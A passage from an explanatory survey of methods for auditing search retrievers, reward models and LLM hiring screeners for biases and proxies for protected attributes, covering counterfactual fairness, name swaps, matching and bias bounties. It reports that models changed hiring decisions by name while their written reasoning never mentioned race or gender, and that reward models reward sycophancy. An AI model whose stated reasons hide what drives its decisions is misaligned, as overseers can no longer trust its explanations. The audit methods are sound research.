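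Both documents always contained the answer, but the retrievers tended to score the first higher. The preferences for short, early and literal matches were the strongest. For literal matches, the t-statistic was 14.4 for Contriever (the version trained on MS MARCO) and 16.6 for Dragon+. Dividing t by √250 gives average differences of 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations, which are large effects.

Another test compared the evidence with a sentence that named the subject but not the answer. Most retrievers gave the document with the answer a higher score, but the effect was often weaker than those in the table. The unsupervised version of Contriever gave a higher score to the document without the answer.

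Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases in pairs of documents. One document gave the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence that mentioned the subject but did not answer the query. The other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The six dense retrievers in the main study ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. Two other models that need more computation, ColBERT and ReasonIR-8B, did so in 7.6% and 8.0%.

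These figures show how badly the retrievers can fail, but not how often they do. In one example, the answer to a question about a video game sits between two copies of the same text about a Nigerian town, and few real pages would look like that. The pairs also don't show how far a document would move in a real list of candidates. Some of the preferences may be harmless, since someone looking for a date of birth may be happy with the shorter of two pages that both give it.

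### A smaller t without a smaller bias

Many search systems use a language model to rewrite the user's query before the retriever sees it. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with five ways of doing this. Simple rewriting seemed to work best. Across six retrievers and four biases, it reduced the average size of t from 8.72 to 4.02, and the number of significant biases from 21 of 24 to 13.

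But simple rewriting barely helped when the biases were combined. The share of correct choices stayed at 0.0% for one retriever and 0.8% for another, and rose from 2.0% to 3.6% for a third, COCO-DR. The best result, 26% on COCO-DR, came from a method that writes an imaginary answer and searches for documents similar to it. For that method, the researchers had also trained the language model on the source article, which isn't possible in a real search without already knowing which article contains the answer.

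The formula for t seems to explain this. If a retriever prefers short documents by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 5 over 200 pairs, t is 2.8. If rewriting makes the scores noisier and the standard deviation doubles, t falls to 1.4 and is no longer significant, although the average preference is the same. Goyal and colleagues found signs of this added noise, since scores correlated more strongly with the position of the answer and with repeated query words after simple rewriting. A reviewer should therefore report the average difference and its confidence interval along with t.

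Adding an imaginary answer to the query more than halved the average t for Dragon+ but nearly doubled it for COCO-DR, so it makes sense to test the retriever with the query rewriting it will use after release.

### Biases in reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran controlled tests on five reward models. Four were close to the best on a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

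The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct answer of about 170 words and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 480 words. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy. The table gives the percentage of problems where the model preferred the correct answer, before and after a correction.

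| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Short, corrected | Long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when they had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when it was longer. The four newer models were biased toward shorter answers. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

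Relying only on the correlation between score and length would have led to a different conclusion. On the more varied RewardBench2, all four newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. Longer answers there may simply be better, or the models may treat length differently outside mathematics. In the controlled test, a language model rewrote only the long answers, so the measured effect could also reflect any other changes it made.

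The correction removes a single direction from the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes the score. If p is the average activation for long answers minus the average for short ones, scaled to length 1, then the correction replaces each activation h with

h − (p · h) p

This nearly closed the gap in three of the models and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It helped Skywork-Llama-8B less.

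The same correction worked well for uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, 22.6 on average. After the correction, the drop was below 2 points for every model. Position bias was harder to correct. When the researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and dataset. The correction greatly reduced the largest biases, which were in DeBERTa, but often made little difference to the newer models.

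Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, was hard to correct. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a model had answered correctly, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced useful agreement. On one set of mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B had accepted 96% of correct suggestions when its own answer was wrong. Removing the direction lowered that rate to 28% and raised the rate at which the model followed wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%.

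Fein and colleagues also say that a simple correction can't fix the bias toward the writing styles of particular language models. The evidence for this bias is weaker because it comes from correlations between style and score (about 0.1 on average, though 0.2 to 0.4 for some models) rather than from edits.

### Properties that act together

Editing one property at a time can miss a proxy that depends on several. In the earlier example, the ranker penalises applications that contain either a campus address or a student society linked to a particular university. If an application contains both, removing only one does not change its rank, so the test misses the penalty. Adding the address to an application that has neither would reveal it. If the ranker instead requires both clues, removing one from an application that has both reveals the penalty, but adding one to an application that has neither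 does not. It is therefore best to test both removals and additions.

The number of edits grows quickly when a reviewer tests combinations of properties. Testing 20 properties separately, with 300 edits for each, takes 6,000 edits. Testing all 190 pairs would take 57,000 and could still miss a proxy that depends on three properties together. Changing several properties at once also makes unnatural inputs more likely, and a ranker's response to text unlike anything in its training data may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary pages.

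These tests can only check properties that someone has already thought of. Fayyaz and colleagues got their ideas for properties to test by studying 60 failed searches with a method that shows how much each pair of words contributes to the score. They saw problems with long documents in 33 of the failures and with the position of the answer in only two, yet position turned out to be one of the three strongest biases. Numbers also caused problems in two failures, but none of the controlled tests covered them.

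## Testing for stand-ins for protected attributes

To test whether a ranker depends on an applicant's sex or race, a reviewer has to decide what else about the applicant, such as their college, jobs and hobbies, would change if that attribute were different. Researchers disagree about how to decide this.

### What counterfactual fairness requires

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a person would have received the same prediction if their protected attribute had been different. Answering this takes a causal model, which consists of:

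- observed variables, such as sex, college and grades;
- background variables, such as talent, which nobody observes and which none of the observed variables cause;
- an equation for each observed variable, which calculates it from its causes.

The calculation then has three steps.

1. Infer the person's background variables from what is known about them.
2. Set the protected attribute to another value.
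3. Keep the background variables, and recalculate everything that depends on the attribute, including the score.

Let A be the attribute, X the person's other features, and S_a the score they would get if the attribute had the value a. The score is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every score s and every other value a′,

P(S_a = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S_a′ = s | X = x, A = a)

The formula uses probabilities because the observed features often don't fully reveal the background variables.

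A score always passes if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly, but the observed features may not include any. Kusner and colleagues had this problem with a survey of 21,790 American law students, because they believed that race and sex had influenced both the students' earlier grades and their entrance exam scores. One of their solutions was to predict the grades and scores from race and sex, and keep only the differences between the actual and predicted values. A model that used these differences predicted first-year law school grades with a typical error of 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the features. This small loss of accuracy may not be a real loss, since the researchers thought the first-year grades were biased too.

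Ignoring a protected attribute can make a score less fair. In another of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of a certain race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. In a simple version, let A be 1 for people of that race and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, and let X = A + U be the taste for red cars. A fair price depends only on U, which the insurer can calculate as X − A. The fair formula therefore uses race, and a formula that ignores it overcharges people of that race.

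This example also shows that editing a single field can raise a false alarm. A driver with A = 1 and U = 0 has X = 1, so the fair score is 1 − 1 = 0. If a reviewer changes A to 0 but leaves X at 1, the score rises to 1 and the formula looks discriminatory. If X, the taste for red cars, also changes to 0, as it should, the score stays at 0.

### From scores to lists

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, adapt the definition to recommenders. Let L_z be the list of top items that a user would get if their sensitive features had the values z, and let X be the user's features that do not depend on Z. The recommender is fair if, for every user, every list and every other value z′,

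P(L_z | X = x, Z = z) = P(L_z′ | X = x, Z = z)

Most recommenders learn from users' past clicks, which may depend on gender or age, so leaving these fields out of the input isn't enough to remove their influence. Li and colleagues let each user choose which features should not affect their recommendations.

In their definition, the attribute belongs to the person who receives the list, such as someone looking for a job. When an employer ranks applicants, it belongs to the people in the list. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that the original definition covers predictions about one person at a time, not decisions in which people compete for places. A reviewer can still apply it to each applicant's score. If changing an applicant's attribute doesn't change their score, it doesn't change their rank among the same rivals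 either. This reasoning fails for language models that read the whole list at once, because the attribute could then affect how the model evaluates the rivals.

### A penalty that the simple test misses

Suppose a ranker scores applicants by merit but subtracts 0.3 from anyone who attended a women's college. A graduate of such a college with merit 0.8 would score 0.5 and rank below a rival who scores 0.6. Amazon once built an experimental recruiting tool with a similar fault. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that the tool downgraded graduates of two all-women colleges.

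| Version of the applicant | College | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | women's | 0.5 | second |
| Only the gender field changed | women's | 0.5 | second |
| Gender changed, and college with it | mixed | 0.8 | first |

The ranker never reads the gender field, so it passes a test that changes only that field. The full test also changes her college to a mixed one, on the assumption that a man with her background would have gone to one and been equally good at the job. This change removes the penalty and reverses the order.

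The same ranker also fails the test for men, though it never penalises them. A man's application doesn't show whether he would have chosen a women's college if he had been a woman. If 5% of women do, a man with merit 0.8 would have had a 5% chance of scoring 0.5 as a woman, whereas his actual score is certain to be 0.8.

### Objections to the criterion

The result depends on a causal model that others may dispute. If the women's college taught the applicant well and added 0.25 to her merit, then as a man at a mixed college she would have had a merit of only 0.55 and still lost to the rival. Researchers have disagreed in this way about grades. Li and colleagues give them as an example of something that does not depend on gender, while Kusner and colleagues treated them as biased by sex.

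Data can't fully settle such disputes. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) adds that conclusions remain sensitive to causal assumptions however large the sample. In defense of causal models, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that intuitive ideas of fairness also rest on causal assumptions, which a model makes explicit. Kusner and colleagues also mention a method for enforcing approximate fairness under several competing models at once. A reviewer can do something similar by reporting how far an assumption would have to change to alter the result. Here, removing the penalty reverses the order unless the college added at least 0.2 to the applicant's merit.

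Some effects of an attribute may be legitimate. The moving company in an earlier example ranked applicants partly by how much they could lift. Sex affects strength, so under the strict criterion the company generally couldn't use lifting ability, even though the job requires it. Path-specific versions of the criterion permit some routes from the attribute to the score and forbid others, so the company could allow the route through strength and block the one through college. But somebody has to decide which routes are acceptable, and Silva agrees that no automated procedure can make such value judgements.

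Silva takes another criticism more seriously. A student from a disadvantaged group may deserve a higher score than their grades suggest, but the same disadvantage may continue at university and make them more likely to drop out, so admitting them might not help them. Silva answers that institutions should bear more of the risk, for example through public funds or easier transfers between courses. That may be right, but testing the ranker can't determine how the university should use the ranking.

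It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race, because race has many aspects and no single intervention changes them all. Webster cites Drage and Mackereth, who argue that race and gender are systems of power that shape how others judge an applicant, and so can't be treated as attributes to isolate. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" can be shorthand for several more specific changes, some of which are possible. For example, changing the name on an application changes the race that a reader perceives. This reply works fairly well for testing rankers, because the application is a ranker's only information about an applicant, but less well for claims about how someone's whole life would have gone.

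The last objection is that this causal reasoning may amount to demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that scores have the same distribution in every group. In the law school model, subtracting the part of a grade that race and sex predict brings the groups' averages together. Rosenblatt and Witter argued in 2023 that the two criteria are basically equivalent, but Silva shows that they coincide only under strong assumptions.

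A ranker can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose it scores applicants by how many standard deviations their test result lies above their own group's average. If the results are normally distributed in both groups, the scores satisfy demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation between the results a person would get as a member of one group and of the other. An applicant who scores 1 would have an expected score of ρ in the other group, which is 0.5 if the correlation is 0.5. The ranker is counterfactually fair only if ρ is exactly 1, and nobody can measure ρ because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. A counterfactually fair ranker can also violate demographic parity, because it may use features that the attribute doesn't cause but that still differ between groups.

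Group averages can hide harm to individuals. Kusner and colleagues describe a score that strongly disfavours half of a group and strongly favours the other half, so the average effect is zero.

### Swapping names

Most audits of hiring tools avoid the causal model by changing only the name on an application and checking whether the decision changes. Economists have done this with human employers for decades, and researchers now do it with language models.

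Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real American job postings. For each posting, they created four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. This tests filtering rather than ranking, but such filters often decide who gets ranked.

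Only pairs with different answers show a preference. Let b be the number in which only the White name got a "yes", c the number in which only the Black name did, and n the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model,

gap = (b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To check that this isn't chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

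A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap in favour of White names was larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, with weaker evidence, and four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave explain the reversal. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

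The net gap can be much smaller than the share of changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Some of these changes may be unrelated to race, since a small model might react to any change of name. Swapping two names associated with the same race would be a suitable placebo test.

### Instability that favours nobody

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows why repeat runs matter as well. The study had four language models write nearly a million résumé summaries, using names from eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. Almost none of the summaries mentioned the name. Two other runs of language models then scored the applicant's fit from 1 to 10.

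The table covers summaries written by Gemma. "Large differences" is the share of applicants whose scores differed by at least two points depending on the name. "Changed decisions" is the share of pairs of names in which one scored at least 6 and the other did not. For example, if three of the eight names score at least 6, then 15 of the 28 pairs (3 × 5) count as changed decisions.

| What the judge read | Large differences, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Large differences, Gemma as judge | Changed decisions, GPT-4o-mini | Changed decisions, Gemma |
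|---|---|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the assessment sentence | 14.0% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups of names scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the résumés. When they read only the assessment, the differences between groups were negligible, but individual scores depended more on the name. Auditors comparing group averages would have preferred the assessment-only system.

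However, much of this seems to be ordinary noise. Nghiem and colleagues ran every summary twice with the same name. When changing the name produced an unusually large difference in the wording of the assessment, rerunning the summary with the same name also did in 72% to 88% of cases. If the two were unrelated, the figure would have been about 20%. Names mostly made a difference for applicants whose assessments were unstable anyway. Repeat runs are therefore an easy way to find applications that need a human reader, and they require no information about race or gender.

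### What a name signals

A name can also suggest social class, as Webster notes, and often age, religion or a family's country of origin. If a test compares typically working-class Black names with typically upper-class White ones, a preference for the second group could reflect class rather than race. A reviewer should use many names from each group and check whether a few names account for the result. Nghiem and colleagues used 40 first names per group and gave men and women of each race the same surnames, so surnames could not explain a gender gap.

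*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes a design that uses 100 popular names per group and adds an award or a role in a professional organisation that hints at the applicant's group. The addition brings the design closer to counterfactual fairness, because more than the name would differ if the applicant belonged to another group. But an award is also a qualification, so both groups need awards of equal standing.

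### Adding a real company to the prompt

A model can also pass a name-swap test because the test prompt is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real information technology résumés with altered names and asked whether to interview the applicants. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction to avoid bias. With the simple prompts, the four open models favoured one race by less than 2 percentage points.

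The researchers then added the name and location of a real company, such as Meta, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. The largest differences in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, were about 12 points. The results for the commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) depended on the details of the prompt in a way that would have been hard to predict.

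| Prompt for the commercial models | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple, yes-or-no answer | close to zero |
| With Meta's details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's details, written reasoning first | none measurable |
| The same, accepting only the top 10% of applicants | the gap returned |

The last row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The bias was about as large after the researchers removed the phrases about diversity that came from Meta's page, so those phrases probably don't explain it.

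Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also looked for biases that models leave out of their reasoning and found effects of 3% to 5% in hiring, including effects of Black-sounding names in five models.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a stand-in for race. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mainly White one (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included Meta's details, the open models favoured the historically Black colleges. The researchers had tried to match the colleges, but they could still differ in prestige as well as race. The best evidence that race mattered comes from a correction to the models' internal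 activations, which moves every applicant to the midpoint along the direction that separates the two races. Fein and colleagues used a similar correction for length bias in reward models, but theirs removed the direction associated with length. Karvonen and Marks's correction greatly reduced the preference for certain colleges, even though they had found the race direction with a separate set of invented cases that did not involve colleges. Across all their tests, it kept bias below 2.5 points. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

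These prompts were still simpler than a real hiring process, since most had no detailed job description. So it makes sense to run name swaps with the exact prompt, company details and cut-off the employer will use, and to repeat them when any of these changes.

### Résumés without names

Many employers hide applicants' names from reviewers. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding names works when the reviewer is a language model, using 18 models. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. This gave 4,000 résumés with the same qualifications and no names. The models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They also tended to favour applicants whose hobbies and languages suggested Chinese or Caucasian men, and asking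 the models to give a reason before deciding made the bias worse in some cases.

Tan and colleagues concluded that languages reveal ethnicity. One model's F1 score for predicting ethnicity (1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 with all the clues to 0.13 once they removed the languages. But they always removed the languages last, so 0.13 is the score with no clues left.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether nine models could identify a candidate's background from a résumé. All 620 résumés were for jobs in Sydney and listed English as the only language. Each had a short passage about community work and interests that contained clues to one of five backgrounds. The models identified the intended background in 76% of cases overall. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but with subtle clues their success rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. A reviewer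 who tested only obvious clues would conclude that all nine models were equally good at identifying backgrounds.

As with the gender classifiers in earlier sections, a model can identify a group without using that information. When the models scored each résumé out of 100, minority and Anglo applicants' scores differed by less than 0.13 points on average.

The same study shows how a test can create a bias. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two applicants, the selection rate for minority applicants was 0.39 times the rate for Anglo applicants, as it would be if, for example, minority applicants won 28% of comparisons and Anglo applicants won 72%. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever applicant appeared first. They also preferred résumés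 with a neutral passage to those with any ethnic clues, including Anglo ones.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, and it is spurious as a measure of how much ethnicity influenced the models. But a ranker that has to put applicants in order can't rank them as tied, and a very small preference could decide every close comparison. The test should allow ties only if the real system does. If it doesn't, the reviewer should present every pair in both orders and report the difference in scores alongside the share of wins.

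A screener can also look fair because it screens poorly. In Chen and Xiao's study, most models put every applicant on the shortlist, so selection rates could not differ between groups. Webster tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Before trusting a result of no bias, a reviewer should add some obviously unsuitable applicants and check that the ranker puts them last.

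These studies used different models, countries and prompts, and they disagree about which groups language models favour, so a reviewer can't assume which groups a given model will favour. Webster also cites an earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan of retrieval models, the kind closest to a search engine. Those models favoured résumés with White-associated names in 85% of tests.

### Comparing matched people

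For rankers that use tables of data, there may be no name to swap, and changing a single column can produce someone who hardly exists. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give the example of changing an applicant's race but not their postcode in a segregated city. They compare real people instead. For each loan applicant i, they find the applicant j who

- belongs to the other group,
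- had the same outcome, such as repaying the loan, and
- has the smallest distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ from applicant i on financial features such as income and debt, after putting these on a common scale.

They discard pairs that are too far apart. In the women's college example, her match would be a man with merit 0.8. He scores 0.8 and she scores 0.5, so the comparison shows the whole penalty even if no one suspects the college.

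Matching doesn't settle which effects are legitimate. If the college improved the woman's merit, a match on merit lets her keep that benefit. Choosing which features to match on therefore requires the same judgement as choosing which routes to permit in a causal model. Matched people differ in ways that nobody recorded, and Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that their pairs are true counterfactuals. Lenders also don't know whether the people they rejected would have repaid.

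Popoola and Sheppard compared feature attributions as well as predictions within the matched pairs. On a German credit dataset, about 90% of people had the same prediction as their match but a different pattern of attributions under three methods designed to equalise outcomes, compared with 68% under an ordinary neural network. They call this hidden bias. Some of it may be, but matched people have somewhat different features, so their attributions can differ even in a model that treats everyone alike. The difference in score or rank between matched people is easier to interpret.

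### Neutralising a list of proxies

Another substitute is to set all suspected proxies to the same value for everybody. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, divides the features into merit and proxies, gives each proxy the value of the more successful group, and scores the applicant again:

shift = s(x) − s(x with the proxies neutralised)

The method flags a decision if neutralising the proxies moves the applicant across the pass mark. For the woman in the example, the shift is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so with a pass mark of 0.6 the method would flag her rejection. The method needs only two scores per applicant and no causal model, but someone must first list the college as a proxy.

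Barach tested the method on a simple model trained to predict high incomes from the Adult dataset, as a substitute for a hiring tool. The size of the shift identified biased decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups. However, a biased decision was defined as one that changes when the proxies are neutralised, so the test largely measured the method against its own criterion. The "proxies" were also the protected attributes themselves (sex, race and being over forty), which the model received directly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stand-ins such as a college.

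Neutralising the attributes changed 8.0% of decisions, with 7.1% going from acceptance to rejection and only 0.9% from rejection to acceptance. This is strange if everyone received the more favourable value of each attribute. One possible explanation is that the audit counted people over forty as disadvantaged, although they may well earn more than younger people.

Correcting all the flagged decisions raised women's acceptance rate from 8% to 45% of men's. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features on the merit list, such as education and weekly hours, which also correlate with sex. Neutralising those would narrow the gap further, but an employer may have good reasons to consider them.

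## Red teaming for proxies that nobody has named

Most of the tests described so far work only after somebody has named a proxy to test for. In red teaming, people or AI agents try out the ranker however they like and look for failures that no one specified in advance, which can reveal proxies that nobody had suspected.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Prussian war games in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In computing it usually means probing a system as an attacker would, though *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the meaning of AI red teaming "fuzzy". Someone looking for proxies has to notice that something odd keeps ranking first and guess why, which doesn't require attacking the system.

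Anyone who reads several hundred ranked lists will see some patterns that are coincidences, so each suspected proxy still has to be tested with edits and placebos before it counts as a finding.

### Twitter's bias bounty

A well-documented search of this kind took place after release. From January 2018, Twitter used a model to crop photographs for previews. *Image Cropping on Twitter*, the company's own paper (2021), explains that the model scored each point on a grid for saliency, an estimate of how much people tend to look there, and used the highest-scoring point to position the crop. The model in effect ranked the points in one picture. Saliency stood in for importance, which is hard to measure. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), such models learn from records of where people look first, and those people are often college students.

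Twitter said it had tested the model for racial and gender bias before release and found none, according to a Guardian article reproduced on skimmth.is. In September 2020, a PhD student, Colin Madland, tweeted that the previews favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Other users then made test pictures, described in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), that contained both Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, some with Obama at the top and some with McConnell at the top. The model appeared to favour McConnell either way. Swapping the faces ruled out a simple preference for one position. Few of these users had relevant expertise in algorithms, according to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021).

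Twitter's researchers then spent four months on their own study and found that the model tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men. For race, the difference from demographic parity was 4%, according to the BBC's *Twitter algorithm prefers slimmer, younger, light-skinned faces*. Kyra Yee, who worked on the study, told Tech Brew that it was limited in scope and had reduced race to Black and white.

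In July 2021, after partly withdrawing the model, Twitter held a competition to find harms that its researchers had missed. It shared the model and the cropping code with anyone who wanted to enter (Twitter, 2021). Entrants had a week, and the prizes totaled $7,000.

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at EPFL in Switzerland, generated artificial faces that were almost identical but differed in properties such as skin tone, width or age, and compared the model's scores for them. Higher scores went with lighter skin in 37% of cases, a more stereotypically feminine face in about a quarter, and a younger one in 18% (HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*). A human coder judged at least some of these differences by eye, which suggests that Kulynych found higher-scoring versions of a face first and named the differences afterwards. That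 is the right order for finding a proxy that nobody suspects. But when a face becomes lighter, smoother and younger at once, it is impossible to tell from the score which change mattered, so the percentages are better treated as leads for further testing than as measurements of each feature's effect.

Other entrants found that the model rarely selected people in wheelchairs for the crop, favored emojis with lighter skin, and was more likely to show English text than Arabic in memes. A reviewer listing possible proxies for a photo-cropping model would probably not have thought of emojis.

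Outside testers also examined the model for class bias. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* used Dollar Street, a set of pictures with income labels, and found that the model favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. Since the two results point in opposite directions, the model may not respond to wealth. Cheap rooms might just look busier, and to find out, someone would have to edit the pictures to change how busy the rooms look.

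The competition didn't find everything either. Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley (2022), in *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms*, studied real full-body photographs of women in front of backdrops covered in logos. They found a high rate of crops resembling a "male gaze", focused on the body instead of the face.

When the competition was held, the model had been in use for more than three years on a site with about 200 million daily users. But entrants needed only the model and its code, so a developer could hold the same kind of competition before release.

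### Planning an exercise

The developer first has to decide what the testers will examine. Testing the whole system shows what users will see, while testing the retriever or the final model alone makes it easier to trace a fault. It also helps to give testers the list of proxies already suspected and tell them that reporting these won't count. Twitter did something similar when it asked for a substantial contribution beyond its own paper.

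*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) distinguishes "closed box" testing, which uses only what is publicly available, from "open box" testing, where the organisation provides more. Testers of a ranker should at least have enough access to submit edited items and see the scores as well as the order.

Then the developer has to choose the testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by whether they used professional red teamers, experts in the subject or crowdworkers. It also sorts them by size, from under 100 people to over 1,000, and by whether people worked alone or in teams. For proxies, knowing the subject probably matters more than knowing how to break software. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of noticing a certain proxy. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of a hundred testers notices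 it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Five people who know the subject, each with a 20% chance of finding the proxy, would do slightly better than the hundred, at 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. If all hundred share a blind spot, hiring another hundred like them won't help.

Red teamers with similar backgrounds may share blind spots. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming of generative AI. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. The interviews showed that little testing was designed around users, and that some harms to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. A team with a similar makeup might easily overlook a proxy that disadvantages older applicants.

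The budget has to cover checking as well as searching. Twitter's team had about four weeks to plan its competition. A few hours before the deadline it had eight entries, and by the next morning it had about four times as many. The team then had less than 48 hours to read and grade them all. Most of the other competitions that Kucenko and colleagues describe gave entrants six weeks to two months. A developer who expects thirty hypotheses and wants 300 edits and 300 placebos for each would need 18,000 rewritten items.

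Organizers should decide what counts as a finding before anyone starts. Twitter required a written account of the harm and code that reproduced it, and four judges scored the entries on criteria such as severity and the number of people affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected to scoring by the number of people affected because it discourages people from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people. Twitter's team seems to have run into a similar problem, since they had to create "honorable mentions" for important findings that scored too low to win. The code requirement is also a barrier for people who can't program, and Kucenko and colleagues want bounties to be open to them.

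A simpler rule would be enough for a ranker. For each finding, testers should name the property, state whether it raises or lowers an item's rank, give a few pairs of items that show the effect, and explain why the property shouldn't matter. They can write this in plain words and leave the edits to the developer's staff.

The staff should confirm a finding on new items, because the tester's own examples inspired the hypothesis and so will fit it. Somebody then has to fix the problems the exercise found and check that the fixes haven't caused new ones. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "performative" without this step.

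Few organisations have paid the public to do this work. Kucenko and colleagues searched for such programmes, known as bias bounties, and found five, all run by American organisations and launched between 2021 and 2024.

### Letting a language model propose the reasons

A language model can do some of the guessing. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a small language model to read two answers to the same prompt and suggest why a particular reward model scored one of them higher. Training takes five steps:

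1. GPT-4o reads 4,825 pairs of answers, along with which answer the reward model preferred, and writes short reasons, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." The small model learns to write reasons like these.
2. The small model then explains 4,000 pairs, with four attempts at each, and software removes the duplicates.
3. Another language model checks that the behaviour is present in the higher-scoring answer and absent or weaker in the other, and marks the phrases that show it.
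4. A language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and, separately, removes it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.
5. The small model trains again, this time to favour reasons that passed over reasons that failed.

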